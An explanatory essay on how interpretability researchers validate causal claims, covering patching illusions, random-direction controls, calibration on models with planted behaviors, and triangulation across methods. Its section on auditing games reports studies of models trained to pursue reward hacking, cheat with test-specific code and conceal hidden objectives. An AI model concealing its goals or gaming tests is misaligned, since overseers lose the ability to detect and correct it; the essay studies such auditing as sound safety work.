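An edit can also work through a part of the model that plays no role in its ordinary behavior. This can happen even in patching, which is more careful than steering because the researcher doesn't choose an arbitrary strength. They run the model on a source prompt, measure the activation's component along a direction $v$ of length one, and copy that component into the run on a target prompt:

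$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,v$$

A toy model has a layer with two activations, and its output is ten times the second one. The source prompt produces $(1, 0)$ and the target prompt produces $(-1, 0)$, so the output is 0 for both. The first activation distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is zero on both prompts.

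Now patch along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source's component is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the target's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The difference is $\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying it by $v$ gives $(1, 1)$. The patched activation is therefore

$$h' = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

and the output jumps from 0 to 10. It looks as if $v$ carries information that the model uses to produce its output. But copying the whole source activation would have given $(1, 0)$ and an output of 0. The patch took a difference from a coordinate that the model ignores and turned it into a change in a coordinate that never varied naturally.

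Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and found what they regard as a real case in GPT-2. They used the task in which the model must name the person who receives an object, and looked for a direction that represents which of the two names came first. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusted a direction in one layer's neurons until patching along it had the desired effect on the answer. The resulting patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. The reduction shrank to 13.5 percent when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. Patching the entire layer increased the preference by 8 percent.

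At least three quarters of the dimensions in that layer have no effect on its output, so a search has many ignored directions to combine with dormant ones. In the residual stream, by contrast, DAS found a direction that reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to reverse it on average. Removing the ignored part still left a reduction of 127.5 percent. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching is less prone to the illusion there, which is reassuring for the many SAEs that read the residual stream.

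In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and show that removing the ignored part can also make a genuine direction look spurious. In a tiny network that copies its input, they patched the one neuron that Makelov and colleagues regard as carrying the signal, which raised the output from 1 to 5. Without the ignored part of that direction, the output rose only to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the original increase. They add that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in only about 4 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure.

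Wu and colleagues are right that this check alone can't discredit a direction. Their second objection is less convincing, because several components often contribute to one answer, and a component can matter without changing the answer on its own. But neither objection explains the whole-layer result. If the layer normally passed the rest of the model information about which name came first, replacing all its activations should have weakened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might instead contain two signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch might separate them. Even then, the layer as a whole would not explain the model's ordinary answer.

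This problem affects SAE latents less than DAS directions, because SAE training doesn't reward directions for changing the output. The risk increases if a researcher steers with thousands of latents and keeps the one with the strongest effect, because this also selects a direction for changing the output.

### How often edits take an unnatural route

Edited activations usually differ somewhat from natural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found measurable differences for SAE reconstructions, DAS and patches based on the difference between two averages in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They note that some patching experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

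The difference is often harmless, because later layers may ignore it. It becomes a problem if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, then added the difference between the class averages to two examples of B. Both switched to A, but in one of them, the entire score for A came from a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class. They stress that whether this matters depends on the claim. It would not matter to someone who only wants to control the network, but it would undermine an account of how the network normally recognizes A.

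In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how easily this happens in real language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary behavior did not change, but an edit could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched a pathway off to see whether a successful edit had depended on it.

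Methods that search for an effective direction did badly. On a pronoun task, where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes came mainly through the planted pathways, provided that these left visible traces in individual neurons. The share was much lower on a grammar task with a stronger natural signal, at most 7 percent in GPT-2. Checking that an edited activation looked natural didn't help. On the pronoun task, edited activations that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that succeeded genuinely.

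Liu and Chen got better results by examining what happened after the edit. They restricted each later neuron to the range it covers when natural prompts lead to the same answer, then measured how much of the decision survived. If most of it disappears, the edit relied on unusual activity. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successes from standard edits failed this test. The main exception was a form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that was not allowed to use the most obvious directions. About 30 percent of its successes on the grammar task failed (49 of 154 in one setting).

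The low rate for standard edits is encouraging, but the test misses nearly all successes of one kind. In models with planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94 percent of the successes that pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but at most 2.6 percent of those where each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The experiments also did not include steering with SAE latents, for which the rate could be higher or lower.

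### Random directions and side effects

Damage to a model can look like a specific effect. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random latent brought refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe requests. Someone searching for a latent that turns refusal off could therefore have concluded that almost any latent did so. Steering with the study's selected latent made models refuse unsafe requests more often, which is much better evidence of a specific effect because random steering did not do this. Ablating the flattery latent carries the same risk of misreading damage, since the model might stop calling a story masterful only because it can barely write a sentence.

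Random directions can have consistent effects too. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chat models adopt, steered a model at three depths with random directions and with selected SAE latents. Between 69 and 85 percent of the random directions had no consistent effect, compared with 21 to 26 percent of the latents. A consistent effect was therefore 2.4 to 5.3 times as common among the latents, depending on the depth. If those rates applied to right and wrong causes of the praise, a researcher who was 60 percent confident in the flattery latent should become 78 to 89 percent confident after it passes the steering test. That gain is useful but much smaller than a striking steered reply might suggest. The real ratio could be lower, because only the latents had already passed a filter.

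A fair control therefore has to go through the same selection as the candidate. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) used an SAE to find useful directions among existing steering vectors, then interpreted and filtered them. When the study replaced the SAE's candidates with randomly chosen vectors and kept the same filter, the vectors that passed still beat a standard baseline in five of seven comparisons, so some of the method's success came from the filter. The SAE also contributed, since it beat random selection in six of the seven comparisons and produced 36 vectors that passed the filter, compared with 13 from random selection.

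OpenAI's attribution study needs a similar control. Its charts show the typical effect of a random latent, but the provocative latent was the best of up to 200 tested in each case. A fair test would compare it with the best of an equally large set of random latents. An effect of 53 points may well be larger than that of the best random latent, but the typical range doesn't show that it would be.

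The same principle applies to claims about where a behavior is located. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that a successful edit to one component does not show that editing it was necessary, or that it was the best place to edit. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location. In their example, edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the full model, and they conclude that success alone is little or no evidence that a location encodes the behavior. Their conclusion applies most strongly to edits tuned by an optimizer. Setting one latent to zero leaves far less to tune, so it is harder to succeed in the wrong place.

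Measuring unrelated abilities helps detect general damage. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) steered four models toward solving math problems and measured their average accuracy over 11 tasks. Directions extracted for the purpose changed the average by +1.3 to −6.6 points, while random directions lowered it by 9 to 13 points. A specific direction can thus do less harm to other abilities than a random one, which a researcher who measured only the target behavior would miss.

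### Controls that make an intervention more informative

Readers can judge an intervention better if the paper states the assumptions behind it. None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's audit (May 2026) had a section for this, though six discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu also found no such section in a wider audit of 30 papers, but two people coded those papers from their titles, abstracts and other basic information, so they could easily have missed a section in the main text. The smaller audit searched the main text, so it is better evidence that papers lack these sections. Under the stricter of two counting rules, 19 of the 30 papers in the wider audit, including all six on SAEs, treated a validation score as causal support without separately stating the assumptions.

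For SAE steering, Lin and Liu single out the assumptions that the dictionary divides the activations the way the model does and that its latents do not break down into simpler ones. A successful edit tests neither assumption. The table below lists controls for several other assumptions that are easier to test.

| Control | Result that would count against the flattery latent |
|---|---|
| Ablate it at its natural strength and sample new replies | The praise continues |
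| Ablate other latents that were equally active | The replies become just as sober |
| Put random candidates through the same selection | The best of them works just as well |
| Vary the steering strength | The effect appears only far above natural levels |
| Measure coherence and unrelated tasks | The model gets worse at these too |
| Patch the whole layer from a run without the praise | The praise continues, although patching the latent alone reduces it |
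| Hold later neurons within their natural ranges | The effect of the edit disappears |
| Use graders who do not know which replies came from the edited model | The difference in flattery disappears |

*REINS* (2026) suppresses SAE latents to change how models refuse. It reports a simple version of the control for selection, which sets the same number of randomly chosen latents to zero.

If the praise continues after a researcher ablates a latent, that latent may still have been producing it before the ablation. Other parts of a model, normally inactive, sometimes take over after a researcher removes a component. The researcher can look for this by checking whether other components become more active after the ablation.

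For the invented model, the researcher should again use sincere praise of excellent work as the comparison, ablating the latent on both the muddled story and an excellent one. If only the muddled story loses its praise, the latent does something specific to undeserved praise. If both stories lose it, the latent does cause praise, but "flattery" was the wrong label.

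## Testing a tool where the cause is already known

So far the researcher has tested a single latent. They could instead test the SAE itself on models with planted habits. Suppose a colleague trains twenty models, each with a hidden habit, and records what caused it. If the SAE leads the researcher to the recorded cause in eighteen of them, they have a reason to trust it on the model that praised the short story. Scientists call this calibration. It is a good reply to the charge of circularity because the reference answers come from the colleague's records, not the SAE.

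The reply works only if the model that praised the story resembles the twenty models with planted causes. Physicists and the philosophers and sociologists who study them have argued about a similar condition for decades.

### The experimenters' regress

In 1985, the sociologist Harry Collins described a problem he called the experimenters' regress. Scientists trust a result if it comes from a good instrument, and they recognize a good instrument by its correct results. If nobody knows the correct result in advance, they can't verify the instrument or the result without already trusting the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Collins thinks that scientists escape the regress through negotiation, which depends on their careers and social interests rather than on reasoned judgment.

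Some experiments avoid this problem. Collins also followed a scientist who struggled to build a certain kind of laser. A working one could vaporize concrete (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Experiment in Physics*), so nobody doubted which lasers worked. Interpretability tools have no such obvious sign of success.

Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed to have detected gravitational waves. Six other experiments found none. Either Weber's detector was faulty or the other six were, and nobody had ever observed a wave that could be used to tell which.

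Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, answers that scientists can check an instrument on a surrogate, a known signal that stands in for the unknown one. Weber's critics sent pulses of acoustic energy into the detectors. Boyd reports in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* that all six of the critics' experiments detected the pulses with high efficiency, while Weber's apparatus missed them. Physicists therefore had a reason to distrust Weber's result whether or not gravitational waves exist.

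The argument from calibration has two premises:

1. The instrument gives correct results in cases where somebody knows the answer independently.
2. The unknown case is like those cases in every way that affects whether the instrument works.

Together, the premises make it likely that the instrument is right about the unknown case. Collins attacks the second premise. Calibrating a voltmeter with known voltages assumes that an unknown voltage will act on the meter in the same way, which Collins considers almost too slight an assumption to mention. The assumption matters much more when the phenomenon is new. Collins points out that Weber could have defended his detection for longer by disputing whether the surrogate pulses mimicked gravitational waves.

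Franklin replies that the surrogate is clearly adequate in most experiments and that the search for gravitational waves was unusual. Weber suggested that real pulses might be longer than expected and that the critics' method of analysis might miss them. The critics then searched for long pulses and applied Weber's method to their own data, and still found nothing. So the second premise is partly testable. If someone names a possible difference between the known and unknown cases, researchers can vary the known cases in that respect.

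This is a good answer to Weber, but it helps less with the flattery latent. Weber's critics had a theory of how a gravitational wave should affect a detector. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model stores an unplanned habit, so researchers may not know which differences to test.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Boyd, following the philosopher Uljana Feest, separates two problems that Collins's term combines. The first is the circle between an instrument and its own results, which calibration breaks. The second is that someone had to measure the surrogate with another instrument, which needed its own calibration, and so on. Boyd answers that scientists stop at provisional assumptions, which later results can overturn.

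This chain looks short when the habit was planted, because the colleague knows what they trained the model to do. They can still be wrong about what they planted, as physicists were in 2010. LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, and its partner Virgo had agreed to let a few members secretly add simulated signals to the data. That September, the analysts saw what looked like two black holes merging, and calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was strong enough to announce a discovery. They then opened a sealed envelope and learned that the signal was simulated.

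According to the envelope, however, the simulated merger involved a neutron star and a black hole, in a different part of the sky. The injection software had used an outdated signal model and had a sign error at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both faults, they recovered the right values. If they had scored their analysis against the envelope without checking the software, they would have blamed the analysis for errors in the reference answer.

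Training a model is much less exact than adding a signal to data. Examples meant to teach a model to flatter might teach it to praise everything warmly, and an SAE that correctly detected this would receive a lower score.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behavior in a model and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams could have failed, and one did, so the result is evidence that audits can work. But all four teams searched the same model for the same objective, so we can learn little from the result about other objectives or any one tool. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

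AuditBench makes the game repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behavior in two ways, training the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behavior, or on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behavior, either on rewritten answers that didn't reveal it or with a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original answers that did. The 14 behaviors, two ways of planting and two ways of concealing give the agent 56 models to search.

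The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. The most successful of the three, which had the investigated model continue raw text, raised the rate to 58.0 percent. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

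Five of the tools read or changed activations. The table shows their average effect on the success rate, in percentage points, compared with chat alone.

| How the behavior was planted | Concealed with rewritten answers | Concealed with KTO |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents** | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| **Conversations** | Less than 1 either way | −3.8 |

The four cells have the same 14 behaviors and differ only in training, but that difference was enough to remove the benefit. Someone who calibrated these tools on the top-left cell would have been wrong about the other three, and an unplanned behavior probably differs from all four cells more than they differ from one another. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate tools on many kinds of models, because nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble.

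A tool can score low even when it provides relevant information. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed relevant latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The benchmark therefore measures the tool and its user together. It also provides little evidence about whether SAEs help with flattery, because the agent reliably identified that behavior by chatting with the model.

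### Matching directions with no effect

Even with a reliable reference answer, researchers can score a tool on the wrong thing. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a study from July, used a toy network in which the true directions are known exactly. It compresses 32 features into eight numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

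Each column $W_i$ is the direction for one feature. Training dropped the ten least important features, which left 22 directions for an SAE to find. Bal matched each one to the latent with the closest direction, ignoring sign. A direction is commonly counted as found if its cosine similarity with the latent's direction is at least 0.90. Bal then gave the network inputs containing only one feature, ablated the matching latent and measured the change in the output.

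In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 closest latents had no effect on the output, because they were never active when their feature was present. Bal's abstract seriously overstates this result by presenting the 77 percent as a share of the latents that met the 0.90 standard. SAEs with these settings found only about 11 percent of the directions by that standard, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 latents, with a similarity of 0.92, as meeting it. After Bal retrained the SAEs with tighter control over randomness, 15 of the 18 matches that met the standard in the poor SAE affected the output, as did 20 of 22 in a good SAE.

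The exceptions in the good SAE had similarities above 0.999. They arose because the network had stored some features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, $d$ and $-d$, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. If $d$ has length one and the encoder reads along it, the latent's activity on the second feature is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(d \cdot (-d)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$$

although the similarity, with its sign ignored, is a perfect 1. Ablating the latent does nothing to the second feature. But when Bal forced one such latent to a negative value, the second feature's output rose about 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. The latent could control a feature that it never detected.

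Part of the error comes from the score rather than the SAE, because a comparison that kept the sign would have rejected these matches. But a researcher who had calibrated the SAE on directions alone would have counted those features as found.

Bal also tried the method on GPT-2, where nobody knows the true directions. Bal estimated them for 83 concepts from example prompts and lowered the standard to 0.5. Seven matches met that standard, and one of them was never active on its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, and Bal does not expect the toy network's rates to carry over to real models.

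### How a known-cause test becomes circular

A test on planted causes can also favor the tool being tested because of how researchers build the cases, choose them or describe the answers.

AuditBench gives an example of the first. The tool that had models continue raw text succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 percent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but its overall rate of 58.0 percent implies an average of about 31 percent on the models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits the format of the documents. It may be good at recovering documents from a model's training data, which would not help it find a habit that no document describes.

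An SAE would have a similar advantage if the colleague planted flattery by adding a fixed direction to the model's activations, because SAEs look for directions. Bal's toy network also stores every feature as a direction, so an SAE's failure there is more informative than its success. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on a single narrow behavior changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so their models may also be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerged more diffusely.

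Researchers can introduce selection bias while developing a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned theirs on 12 of the 56 models. One of these 12, a model skeptical of AI regulation, is their best example for SAEs. The agent identified its behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The improvement is large, but the team had already used this model to decide how the tool should work, much as a double-dipped analysis uses its test data to choose voxels. Three other tools reached 14 or 15 of 16 on the same model. A benchmark's makers could introduce a worse bias by discarding every planted behavior that their favorite tool failed to find.

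The wording of the reference answer can also hide errors. AuditBench's flattery behavior is to flatter the user in "a sensible and appropriate way", which describes warm praise almost as well as flattery. A language model comparing an SAE's label with that description might accept either "warm praise" or "flattery". To test whether an SAE distinguishes the two, the colleague could train one model to praise everything and another to praise only good work. They should write both descriptions before anyone looks at the latents.

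### From planted causes to the short story

If the researcher's SAE passes a fair test of this kind, the result better supports the flattery latent as the cause when the test matches the researcher's task. The agent in AuditBench had to discover *what* a model did, whereas the researcher already knows that the model praised a bad story and wants to know *why*. Planting a behavior also doesn't reveal all of its causes. Sheshadri and colleagues know the training cause because they wrote the training data, but they don't know which internal state carries the behavior. Bal knows the internal causes exactly, but only in a network that does not produce language.

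The test also has to measure false alarms, because the likelihood ratio depends on them and a success rate doesn't include them. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior, and a run counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong. LIGO's analysts faced a stricter test for false alarms, because they knew that the envelope might contain no signals. The researcher's colleague could similarly include some models with nothing planted.

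Even perfect results would leave the second premise open. Suppose that on planted models a test based on the SAE passes 90 percent of real causes and 10 percent of wrong ones, as in the earlier example where a pass raised confidence from 60 to 93 percent. Now suppose there is only an even chance that unplanned behaviors are alike in the relevant ways, and that otherwise the test passes half of all causes, right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then

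$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.3$$

and a pass raises confidence to 78 percent. If the test made no mistakes on planted models, the figure would still be only 82 percent. Adding more planted models of the same kind cannot raise that ceiling. The researcher has to find out whether unplanned behaviors are alike, and the most direct way is to calibrate on some of them.

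In May 2026, GWOSC's *Astrophysical Calibration of GW Detectors* reported the first use of gravitational-wave signals to calibrate the detectors, based on two loud events. This works because general relativity predicts what such a signal should look like and other detectors record the same event. Interpretability researchers could test an SAE on an unplanned behavior in a similar way, but they would first have to establish the behavior's cause without the SAE.

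## What makes two methods independent

Suppose the researcher checks the SAE's finding by training a probe on sincere and insincere compliments and running it on the reply about the short story, and the probe also points to flattery. This result is new evidence only to the extent that it might have been different if the SAE were wrong. Triangulation means testing one claim by several methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, so its value depends on how the methods' errors are related.

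### Independent errors

Triangulation requires that an error in one method not make an error in the other more likely, both when the proposed cause is real and when it isn't. The two methods' results can still be related, and good methods should often agree, because both respond to the true cause.

Let $H$ be the claim that the flattery latent caused the praise, and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be endorsements of that claim by two methods. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, require that each endorsement supports $H$ on its own and that

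$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid H) = P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid H)$$

$$P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{not } H) = P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)\,P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H)$$

Two methods are conditionally independent if someone who already knew whether the latent was the cause could not predict one method's result any better by learning the other's. The definition of circular validation rests on the same idea, that the confirmation step may depend on the discovery step only through the true cause. When the methods are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratio for both endorsing the latent is the product of their separate ratios.

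Suppose each method gives a positive result for a true cause with probability 0.8 and for a false one with probability 0.2, and the researcher starts out 20 percent confident that the flattery latent is the cause (odds of 1 to 4). One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises their confidence to 50 percent. A second, independent positive result brings the combined ratio to 16 and their confidence to 80 percent.

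Now suppose the SAE and the probe share a fault, such as mistaking warm praise for flattery, and that in 10 percent of the cases where the proposed cause is false, this fault makes both endorse it. Each method still endorses 20 percent of false causes overall, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the fault. In the other 90 percent of cases, each must therefore err at a rate $q$ for which $0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2$, so $q = 1/9$. The probability that both endorse a false cause is

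$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^2 \approx 0.111$$

With independent errors it would be only 0.04.

| How the two methods are related | Both endorse a true cause | Both endorse a false cause | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent errors** | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 80% |
| **Shared fault in 10% of false cases** | 0.64 | 0.111 | 5.8 | 59% |
| **Two copies of one method** | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 50% |

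An independent second method would have added 30 percentage points to the researcher's confidence. With the shared fault, it adds only 9.

### Why more methods may not help

Suppose now that $n$ methods share a fault, which makes all of them endorse a false cause with probability $c$. They can't all endorse a true cause with a probability above 1, so

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{all endorse} \mid H)}{P(\text{all endorse} \mid \text{not } H)} \le \frac{1}{c}$$

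however large $n$ is. With $c = 0.1$ the ratio can't exceed 10, and a researcher who starts at 20 percent can't get above 71 percent. To reach 95 percent they would need a ratio of 76, which is impossible unless $c$ is below about 1.3 percent.

In the example, the ratio doesn't even approach its limit. Three methods with the shared fault give

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/9)^3} \approx 5.1$$

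which is less than two of them gave, and five give 3.3, which is less than one gives alone. Five methods that each miss a fifth of true causes will all endorse a true one only a third of the time, while the shared fault makes them unanimous whenever it occurs. A dissenting result can therefore be reassuring. If exactly two of the three methods endorse the latent, the ratio is about 13, because the fault would have misled all three. Real faults are less consistent than this, so the figures are only illustrative, but unanimous agreement among methods that often err should make a researcher wonder what they have in common.

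A third method without the fault is far more useful. If its errors are independent of the other two methods' errors, a positive result from it multiplies their ratio of 5.8 by 4 and raises the researcher's confidence to 85 percent.

All of these calculations assume that $c$ is known. Stegenga and Menon doubt that experimenters can usually tell whether the two equations hold. A researcher can partly check this on models with planted causes, by giving both methods 100 false causes and counting how many they both endorse. The count should be about 4 if the methods are independent and about 11 if they have the shared fault. Like any other calibration, this check detects only faults that also occur in the planted models.

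### Different tools, shared mistakes

Scientists often judge whether two methods are independent by how different they look, such as whether they use different materials, instruments or theories. Stegenga and Menon argue that such differences don't guarantee that the methods' errors are independent. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, biologists thought they had found a new structure inside bacteria, which they called the mesosome. They saw it under electron and light microscopes, in cells fixed in several ways, and apparently in living bacteria treated with a special stain. Most biologists now think the mesosome was created by a preparation technique that these observations shared.

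Methods that share a weak point can still reach a true conclusion. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of test to argue that DNA was the substance that transformed one type of bacteria into another. Critics replied that all six used the same purified sample, which might have contained traces of an active protein. The criticism was fair, because contamination could have skewed all six results in the same way, but the conclusion was correct. Some shared assumptions also don't matter. Stegenga and Menon see no problem if two methods both rely on a well-confirmed theory such as wave optics, since the chance that the theory leads to a wrong result is negligible.

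An SAE, a probe and an attribution score may all use activations from the same layer on the same few prompts. If the cause operates at another layer, or if the prompts always combine flattery with warm praise, all three methods can be wrong for the same reason.

Methods that share no equipment can also fail to be independent. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Sixty percent of the La Jolla suspects are blond and 60 percent have type A blood, compared with 40 percent of the others in each case, so either clue alone points to La Jolla. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 percent of the others. Together, the clues lower the probability that the killer is from La Jolla from 50 to 33 percent. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't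 claim that such reversals are common. The example shows that the relation between two results matters, as well as the strength of each.

### Programs written separately

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and a system takes a majority vote among the results. They hoped that keeping the teams apart would make their errors independent, so that two versions would rarely fail at the same time.

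Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this in the 1980s. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests.

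If the program versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Students at different universities couldn't have copied one another, yet one program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and a program from California failed all 323 of them too. By chance, those two programs would be expected to share less than one failure.

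Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. About half the faults occurred in two or more programs.

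The tenfold excess does not transfer directly to interpretability. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail on the same test without making the same mistake. Triangulation goes wrong only when two methods point to the same wrong cause. The experiment also tested versions of only a single, fairly small program. Still, it is strong evidence that having people work separately does not make their errors independent.

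Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations, and both could apply to interpretability tools. One is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all false causes closely resemble the true one, as warm praise resembles flattery. Each method endorses 38 percent of these lookalikes and only 2 percent of the other false causes, which still averages 20 percent. Even if the two methods' errors on any particular cause are independent, the probability that both endorse a false cause is

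$$\frac{0.38^2 + 0.02^2}{2} \approx 0.072$$

The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 8.8, and the researcher's confidence falls from 80 to 69 percent, even though the methods share no parts.

The other explanation is that ordinary testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. This could happen when interpretability researchers tune several tools on the same benchmark. They would fix the errors that the benchmark exposes, and each tool would keep the errors that the benchmark misses.

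Now that language models have made N-version programming affordable again, people have started to generate many versions of a program, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But different language models often choose the same wrong answer, so a vote among them can have the same weakness as a vote among the students.

### Convergence and discrimination

Psychologists developed a way to detect this problem in personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) recommends measuring several traits by each of several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well (convergent validity), and better than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity).

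Data from 1934 on schoolchildren show why the comparison is necessary. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The 0.74 came largely from using the same method for both traits, perhaps because classmates who liked a child gave good marks for everything.

The researcher could build such a table for flattery and warm praise, with an SAE latent and a probe for each. If the flattery latent correlates at 0.6 with both the flattery probe and the warm praise probe, the two methods agree on something that isn't specific to flattery. Campbell and Fiske point out that overlap between two methods tends to raise all the correlations between them, so the researcher should compare the correlations for matching pairs with those for mismatched pairs instead of with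 zero. They regard independence as a matter of degree, and think such relative evidence may be the best anyone can hope for in practice.

The comparison covers only the alternatives that someone thinks to include in the table, such as warm praise. It would miss an effort latent that nobody considered, as well as an error that affects only flattery.

### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers of science call a result robust if different methods lead to it. The biologist Richard Levins justified relying on such agreement in 1966 with the phrase "truth is the intersection of independent lies". *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) applies this idea to AI, because an explanation of a model's behavior may be an artifact of the method that produced it, and agreement between different methods helps rule this out.

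The philosopher William Wimsatt put the argument mathematically. If $n$ methods each go wrong independently with probability $p$, the probability that they all go wrong is $p^n$. Three independent methods, each with a 20 percent error rate, would all err less than 1 percent of the time. With the shared fault from the earlier example, they would all err more than 10 percent of the time. Wimsatt also seems to have coined the term "pseudorobustness" for agreement between methods that only look independent.

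Even true independence does not always make variety better than repetition. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that a hypothesis can get more support from one imperfect instrument than from several independent ones. A simple case shows how. Suppose an instrument has a 20 percent chance of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise it gives random results, of which 20 percent are positive. Two positive results from one instrument have a likelihood ratio of

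$$\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2}{0.8 \times 0.2^2} = 7.25$$

while one positive result from each of two such instruments gives

$$\left(\frac{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2}\right)^2 \approx 5.1$$

The single instrument does better because an instrument that gave random results would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

This depends on how an unreliable instrument behaves. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced random instruments with systematically biased ones and found that variety was again the better choice, although the result is less simple when independence comes in degrees. If a fifth of the unreliable instruments in the example always gave a positive result and the rest never did, a second positive from the same instrument would leave the ratio at 2.25, while positives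 from two instruments would raise it to 5.1. An SAE's errors are much more like bias than random noise, so rerunning it can't replace a second method.

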